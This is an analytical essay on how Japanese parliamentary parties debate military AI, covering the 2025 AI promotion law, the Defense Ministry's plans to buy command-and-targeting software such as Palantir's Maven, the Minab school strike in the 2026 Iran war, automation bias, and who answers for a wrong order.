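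In May the bill reached the upper house, where Inoue Satoshi asked for the law to ban military use of AI. Japan Press Weekly's *JCP Inoue calls for ban on military use of AI* (2025) gives his reasons. The Ground Self-Defense Force received its first budget for attack drones that year, and its chief of staff, Morishita Yasunori, had said in February that the force would become more lethal. US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, after meeting Japan's defence minister in March, had also looked forward to improving the two countries' "lethality". Inoue asked whether the ministry would let the force adopt Hegseth's position. Kegoya replied that greater lethality would be one factor in reducing Japanese casualties.

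The answer is franker than the pledge, and it does not breach the government's doctrine, because a deadlier drone would not necessarily increase the total force Japan uses and might end an invasion sooner. But it gave Inoue no limit on how lethal the forces might become. It also treated protecting Japanese troops as a reason for more killing power, whereas ministers had earlier told the Diet that unmanned systems would protect troops by taking over surveillance and bomb disposal.

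In the lower-house committee, the Liberal Democrats, Komeito, the Constitutional Democrats and the Japan Innovation Party voted for the bill. The Communists and Reiwa Shinsengumi, a small left-wing party, voted against it. Japan Press Weekly dates the vote to 18 April, but the committee's supplementary resolution on the bill is dated 24 April. Its first points cover human dignity, research on keeping AI in line with human values, and sexual deepfakes. The upper house passed the bill on 28 May (The Japan News, *Japan’s House of Councillors passes AI promotion bill*, 2025), and the Communists and Reiwa again opposed it.

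These votes are poor evidence of what the parties think about weapons. A member could support the law for the sake of Japanese industry and still want strict rules on drones. Defeating the law would not have stopped the research that Shiokawa attacked, because the agreement with Washington and the Defense Ministry's AI policy both came before it. Inoue's proposed clause would have made a difference, but the law as passed concerns laboratories and companies more than the Self-Defense Forces.

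### What each party wants

The Communists have the clearest position. They oppose all military use of AI, as Shimbun Akahata repeated in a July 2026 editorial, and they also want a treaty on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). On 1 December 2026, according to the party's Tokyo committee, Yamazoe Taku told an upper-house committee that Japan should lead efforts toward legally binding rules on LAWS, and called on the government to stop introducing command AI into the Self-Defense Forces. A ban on all military AI would reach much further than a treaty on LAWS, but the two demands are compatible if the treaty is a first step.

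A ban on AI would stop harmless software that forecasts demand for spare parts, but it might allow an older gun that fires automatically by fixed rules, because such a gun need not contain AI in the modern sense. A ban on autonomous attack would allow the software and stop the gun, so it better fits the objection that a machine should not decide whom to kill. A ban on AI makes sense for someone who objects to Japan's military strength as such, and Shiokawa's appeal to Article 9 suggests that this is a large part of the party's case. A practical argument for a total ban is that the Diet would not have to argue over how much human involvement is enough.

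The Constitutional Democrats have questioned defence policy closely, but not on AI weapons. In 2023 Shinohara worried mainly that Japan might strike enemy bases when only an ally had been attacked. In May 2024 Mizuno Motoko, speaking for the joint upper-house group of Constitutional and Social Democrats, asked how the new joint command would coordinate with American forces in such a case, and whether the Diet would have a say before a counterstrike. Mizuno also asked about the next-generation fighter programme's staff, costs and intellectual property. The speech, given two months before the 2024 basic policy, did not mention AI, even though the drones that Shiokawa criticised a year later are to accompany next-generation fighters.

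The same group had accepted arms production in principle, with conditions. In May 2023 Kumagai Hiroto told the upper house on its behalf that it recognised the need to strengthen a defence industry that serves exclusive defence under Article 9. He wanted strict checks on subsidies and asked about a time limit on state ownership of arms factories, with the Diet to consider any extension. He also insisted that every measure fit the constitution's pacifism.

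By its own account, the Social Democratic Party is much closer to the Communists. In its answers to a human rights group's July 2025 questionnaire, which did not ask about AI weapons, it firmly opposed enemy-base attack capability, new missile sites and the military use of civilian ports and airports. None of these documents contains a specific demand from the Constitutional or Social Democrats on LAWS or the 2024 basic policy. Nor can one be inferred from general pacifism, because a party may reject missiles that reach the mainland and still welcome an AI mine-hunter. Reiwa's position is also poorly documented. Japan Press Weekly reports its votes against the AI law but not its reasons.

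### After the February 2026 election

Before the lower-house election of February 2026, the Constitutional Democrats and Komeito formed a new party, the Centrist Reform Alliance, though their upper-house members at first stayed in the old parties. The Liberal Democrats won 316 of the 465 seats, more than two-thirds on their own, while the alliance won 49 and the Communists four. The Japan Innovation Party, one of whose members had asked about LAWS in 2017, was by then in government. In a speech that month, the Communist chair, Shii Kazuo, called the result an unprecedented postwar danger, saying it opened the way to a large military buildup and a revision of Article 9.

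The merger also changed policy on the use of force. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Japan's 2026 Election* (2026), the alliance accepts that Japan may constitutionally use force when an attack on another country threatens Japan's survival, as the 2015 security laws provide. The Constitutional Democrats had wanted to repeal the parts of those laws they considered unconstitutional. The alliance's position weakens the objection to AI-assisted counterstrikes on an ally's behalf, but a party can accept the use of force in such a case and still refuse to let software choose the targets.

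The Council goes further and finds that "virtually no opposition party" now challenges the aim of stronger defences. It cites the tens of thousands who protested against the security laws in 2015 and the absence of demonstrations in 2022, when the government announced plans to double defence spending and acquire long-range strike weapons. Diet members then argued mostly about how to pay for the plans.

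This is largely right about where the votes are, but it leaves out too much of the debate. Shimbun Akahata reports that in November 2026 Yamazoe attacked plans to mass-produce and export weapons for a long war. A week later, in the lower house's constitutional commission, the Communist Hatano Kimie argued that the problem was Liberal Democratic governments' breaches of Article 9, including their purchase of offensive weapons, and not the article's wording. Jiji Press' *Japan Ruling Bloc Proposes Constitutional Amendment Drafting Panel* (2026) reports that the governing parties asked in April for a committee to draft amendments, in a debate where five opposition parties also set out their views. However, an amendment needs two-thirds of both houses, and is unlikely to get that in the upper house before its next election in 2028.

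Parties that accept the buildup can also disagree about its terms. In December 2025 the Constitutional Democrats' Okada Katsuya opposed scrapping the limits on arms exports because this would let Japan sell lethal weapons, according to Jiji Press' *CDP Clarifies Opposition to Exports of Lethal Weapons* (2025). A dispute over autonomous weapons could take the same form. While in government, Komeito backed larger defence budgets and also pressed for international rules on these weapons, and its lower-house members now sit in the Centrist Reform Alliance.

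## Command AI, responsibility and dependence on the United States

In response to two events in 2026, the Communists shifted their questions about military AI from weapons that fire by themselves to command AI, software that proposes targets or courses of action to commanders. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and American forces relied heavily on the Maven Smart System, a command AI built by the American company Palantir. Japan's Defense Ministry then began planning to buy foreign software for a similar purpose.

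The pledge on fully autonomous weapons hardly applies to such a purchase. CISTEC, a Japanese organisation that works on security export controls, noted in 2025 that proposals to ban lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) are aimed mainly at machines that act with no human involvement. It also distinguished AI used in combat from AI that supports command, intelligence and planning. A commander who must approve every strike is plainly involved, no matter how much of the earlier work the software has done.

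### From detection to the order to strike

In its April 2026 report, which is not official policy, the Defense Science and Technology Board describes Lattice, the American company Anduril's command system. Lattice merges data from many crewed and uncrewed platforms into one picture of the battlefield and uses image recognition to identify the objects in it. Predictive models then estimate what the enemy intends, which targets matter most and how likely an operation is to succeed. The software proposes targets, and once the commander has decided, it sends the decision to the weapons.

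The commander's decision may be the only step in this sequence that a person performs, and it concerns a list that someone else, or software, has drawn up. An officer who sees twenty proposed targets will seldom know what the software left out. The estimate of enemy intentions is probably the hardest part to check, because a later photograph can show whether an object was a launcher but not what its crew meant to do. The ministry's Defense AI Vision of November 2026 reserves the final judgement on an opponent's intentions for people.

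The ministry wants the software mainly for speed. In a June post on X, quoted by Shimbun Akahata, it called better command and communications through AI a precondition for long-range missiles and unmanned systems. According to the same newspaper, ministry officials acknowledged in August that the satellites and command functions supporting those missiles were still limited. They also took note of an American official's testimony that Maven had cut the time between detecting a target and attacking it from hours to minutes.

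Japan is developing its own command software. The board reports that Mitsubishi Heavy Industries began work on it with the Joint Staff in fiscal 2024, for use from the end of fiscal 2026. The board argues that Japan should develop and manage such systems at home because they are central to national decisions on defence. According to the Chinese news site Knews, the Yomiuri newspaper reported in August on a plan to put Japanese AI at the core and add foreign AI to it. According to Beijing Daily, Kyodo reported a week later that the ministry was studying American companies' AI, which would help commanders analyse the fighting, choose targets and issue orders to units.

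In its budget request of 31 August, the Defense Ministry asks for a decision-support system for the Joint Operations Command, the headquarters that runs operations across the services. The system would merge data, help select targets and display the current situation. The ministry wants to introduce it early by using existing foreign technology, while strengthening Japanese technology. It names no supplier and gives no price, leaving the sum to the year-end budget talks. A separate project, the "AI orchestrator", would distribute tasks among several AI models according to each task's difficulty and secrecy.

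### Daimon on Palantir

Daimon Mikishi, a Communist, had raised the purchase on 8 July in an upper-house special committee on digital society and AI. According to Shimbun Akahata, he cited reports that the Self-Defense Forces were considering Palantir's system and argued that it would draw them into the American chain of command. He said it could also lead Japan to abandon exclusive defence and strike first, and added that AI has no notion of exclusive defence.

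Daimon also argued that the ministry's pledge on fully autonomous weapons ruled out such a contract. This does not follow, because a system that leaves the decision to a commander is not a fully autonomous weapon. His point about the alliance was stronger. Japanese troops had already exercised with American forces that used Palantir's software, and he asked whether Japan would have any choice but to adopt it if it wanted to work closely with them.

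Yoshino, the ministry's senior official for cybersecurity and information, answered that the ministry had not decided to introduce the system, but that it was important to promote AI in a way that let Japan and the United States cooperate closely and respond together.

Daimon then said that Britain, Germany and France had all signed contracts with Palantir and later ended them, partly because they feared hampering their own command. Akahata gives no date, contract or government department for any of the three, so this is Daimon's claim, not an established fact. Those details matter because a country might drop a police database but keep a military system from the same company, and only a decision about military command would be a close precedent for Japan.

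### Yamazoe on the lessons of Iran

According to Shimbun Akahata, Yamazoe Taku questioned officials in the upper house's committee on foreign affairs and defence on 1 December, four days after the ministry published the Defense AI Vision. He asked who would take responsibility if AI led to a wrong order or action. Nakano, a senior ministry official, replied that the ministry would "continue to study" the matter.

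Yamazoe next turned to a ministry document on the war with Iran, which credited Maven with making rapid attacks possible. He pointed to reports that over-reliance on the same system had caused the bombing of a school, and asked whether the ministry was ignoring that danger. Akahata records no answer. The document also credited AI with helping to locate senior Iranian officials to be killed in "decapitation" strikes. Asked whether the ministry approved of such pre-emptive attacks, the head of its Defense Policy Bureau said the document did not express an assessment under international law.

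Yamazoe objected that the ministry was avoiding any judgement on the war while citing the benefits of AI in it as a reason to buy. He warned that a foreign command system would make Japan more likely to strike another country's territory first, under the direction of American AI. He also wanted binding rules on LAWS, but Nihon Jiji Shimbun reports that governments could not agree to open negotiations on a binding instrument and will continue drafting rules until 2028. A treaty on LAWS would probably not cover command AI anyway.

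The bureau chief's answer is reasonable in that a defence ministry can study a tactic without approving of the war in which it was used. But software that worked well for the side that struck first may work much worse for Japan, which has promised not to strike first. American and Israeli commanders chose when to begin, and The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Israel targets Iran’s leaders with lethal expertise using new AI platform* (2026) describes how they had met beforehand to divide up the targets. Under exclusive defence, Japan would normally start fighting after an attack, perhaps with damaged headquarters and broken communications.

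The two passages that Yamazoe quoted may also concern different systems. According to the Inquirer, Israel was responsible for hunting Iran's leaders and used a new AI platform to do it. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), however, includes Iran's supreme leader among the targets struck with Maven's help. If the Inquirer is right, the "decapitation" strikes are weak evidence about the American technology that Japan is likely to buy.

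Both Daimon and Yamazoe are Communists, and Akahata's accounts mention no questions from other parties. The closest known question from the Constitutional and Social Democrats came in May 2024, when Mizuno Motoko asked about coordinating the joint command with American forces. Anyone buying command AI for that headquarters has to answer the same question.

### What caused the school strike

An American Tomahawk missile destroyed the primary school in Minab on 28 February, the first day of the war. The Japanese security news site Security Taisaku Lab, summarising Bloomberg, reports that 123 children were killed. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports more than 170 dead, most of them students, and cites a New York Times report that investigators had found the United States responsible.

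According to the site, the Pentagon's internal inquiry found four contributing factors: old information about the target, excessive reliance on Maven, less time for review, and cuts to the staff who worked on civilian harm. Yamazoe was right that investigators had linked the strike to over-reliance on Maven, but wrong to treat that as the only cause. The site's headline, which attributes the strike to a targeting mistake by AI, has the same fault.

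The other three factors do not rule out the software as a cause. An old record can also mislead an officer using a paper map, and the usual safeguard is a second person with time to check. If commanders use software to save time and then remove the people who did the checking, the old record is more likely to go unnoticed. Japan could buy the same product and avoid this by keeping its data current and its reviewers in place, but it would lose some of the speed the ministry wants from the software.

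### Reliance on the machine

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). Many of these had presumably been on file beforehand. O'Connor gives a total of 13,000 after a month, or roughly 400 a day after the first day. If ten teams had shared that work around the clock, each would have had about 35 minutes per target, which may be enough time to compare two images but is hardly enough to wait for a new one.

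RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* describes the risk that such tools become so normal that forces give up human consideration for speed. Former American officials told O'Connor that the systems had largely worked as programmed and that the people behind them may not have been able to keep up. The war with Iran was not over after nine months, and one of the former officials, Steven Feldstein, said leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. He argued that the software was built to produce targets and does not address whether more strikes will win a war.

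The ministry's Defense AI Vision tells personnel to compare AI proposals with other information and their own expertise rather than accept them uncritically. It promises training against automation bias. It says commanders should be able to see, as far as possible, a proposal's assumptions, the information behind it, its likely accuracy and its limits. The ministry also plans to monitor systems in use, reassess them regularly and return to an earlier version when an update causes problems.

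These measures address much of the objection. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026) likewise concludes that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendations. But a junior officer who knows when to object can do little if nobody will wait to hear the objection. Iwata (2026), of the ministry's own research institute, argues that armed forces must keep checking who is able to challenge the AI's advice and whose experience is missing from its data. As reported by Nihon Jiji Shimbun, the Vision sets no minimum time or staffing for review, and the ministry will measure success partly by the speed of decisions, as well as their quality.

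Any army that uses command AI has this problem. It involves Article 9 only when the mistake is about whether an attack on Japan has begun or how much force is needed to stop it.

### Who answers for a wrong order

The ministry's 2024 policy said that "human involvement must be ensured". Its Vision now says that "humans bear ultimate command and responsibility", which *Japan Defence Ministry's new AI vision vows more use, stresses human role* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes as stronger language on human oversight. Under the new wording, no one can use the excuse that the machine decided. But it doesn't answer Yamazoe's question, because "humans" could mean quite a few people.

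Suppose a missile hits an apartment block because the database still lists it as a barracks. The commander approved the strike in the two minutes the procedure allowed. An analyst had doubts about the entry but was never asked. Another office had certified the software, and the supplier had warned in its manual that old data would produce errors. Everyone involved can blame someone else, so responsibility can be unclear even among humans.

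Holding commanders responsible for the orders they give, whatever advice they took, works well if they could have discovered the error. If they couldn't, it punishes the last person in the sequence and leaves those who designed the procedure with little reason to improve it. To divide responsibility fairly, investigators need to know what the software showed and what people did with it. The ministry wants to keep the data and processing that influenced a judgement traceable, but only where this is technically possible and reasonable.

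Nakano's answer is easier to defend for a four-day-old document than for a purchase. The ministry has promised implementation plans that will name who is in charge of each priority project, but managing a project is different from being accountable for a strike. The ministry hopes to introduce the Joint Operations Command's system early, so it would be sensible to settle who may approve which kinds of target, and who is accountable for a faulty database, before the system is in use.

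Most of this, too, applies to every country. The constitutional issue is a wrong decision to fight at all. The government of the day decides whether the three conditions for using force are met, so the cabinet would have to answer to the Diet for that mistake, and no rule about commanders could replace that accountability. The Diet would need to see the software output that ministers received, but secrecy law might prevent this.

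### Independence from American command

Japan and the United States formally still have separate chains of command, and buying Palantir's software would not give an American general the legal right to order Japanese troops to fire. In remarks to a ministry meeting in August, Defence Minister Koizumi Shinjiro called for improvements to the two countries' "respective" command frameworks, in step with the upgrading of American forces in Japan. Daimon's and Yamazoe's warnings are more convincing as claims about what Japan could refuse in practice than as claims about legal authority.

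American satellites might find a missile launcher that seems to be preparing to fire, and the shared system might propose a Japanese missile as the best way to destroy it. American commanders might want the strike within ten minutes, before Japan's cabinet has found that the three conditions are met. The cabinet could refuse, but it would be disrupting a joint plan during a crisis, on evidence it could not examine independently. According to Jiji Press, a ministry official has warned that cooperation will be difficult if the Self-Defense Forces cannot keep up with the American military.

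The Vision responds directly to this concern, saying that the ministry wants its AI to work with American systems while Japan keeps its own decision-making. The ministry also intends to avoid excessive dependence on one product or supplier, and to check whether it could take its data elsewhere when a contract ends. Kojima Hiroaki, a journalist writing for the technology site ASCII, thinks this will be hard to achieve while American companies dominate the field. He suspects that the ministry expects to use their models but wants to be free to switch or stop.

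A buyer can also depend on companies with which it has no contract. RUSI cites reporting that Maven used Claude, an AI model from another American company, Anthropic. A buyer might therefore secure good terms from Palantir and still lose a function because of another company's decision.

The freedom to change supplier is useful in peacetime, but Japan could not replace a command system in the ten minutes before a strike. It would need other protections then, such as being able to run the system without American data and set its own criteria for targets. Daimon is right that AI has no notion of exclusive defence, but engineers could make the software withhold counterstrike targets until the cabinet has determined that the three conditions are met. In a foreign product, they could do this only if the supplier let them alter enough of the software.

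This is the objection most closely tied to Article 9. Other American allies may also fear losing control of their forces, but Japan's constitution forbids it to join some attacks that the United States might consider lawful. The government can answer that weak Japanese software would make Japan more dependent, since it would have to accept American targets without being able to check them. That argument is good if Japan intends to carry out counterstrikes. The Communists oppose such strikes altogether, and under their policy Japan would have much less reason to match the speed of American targeting.
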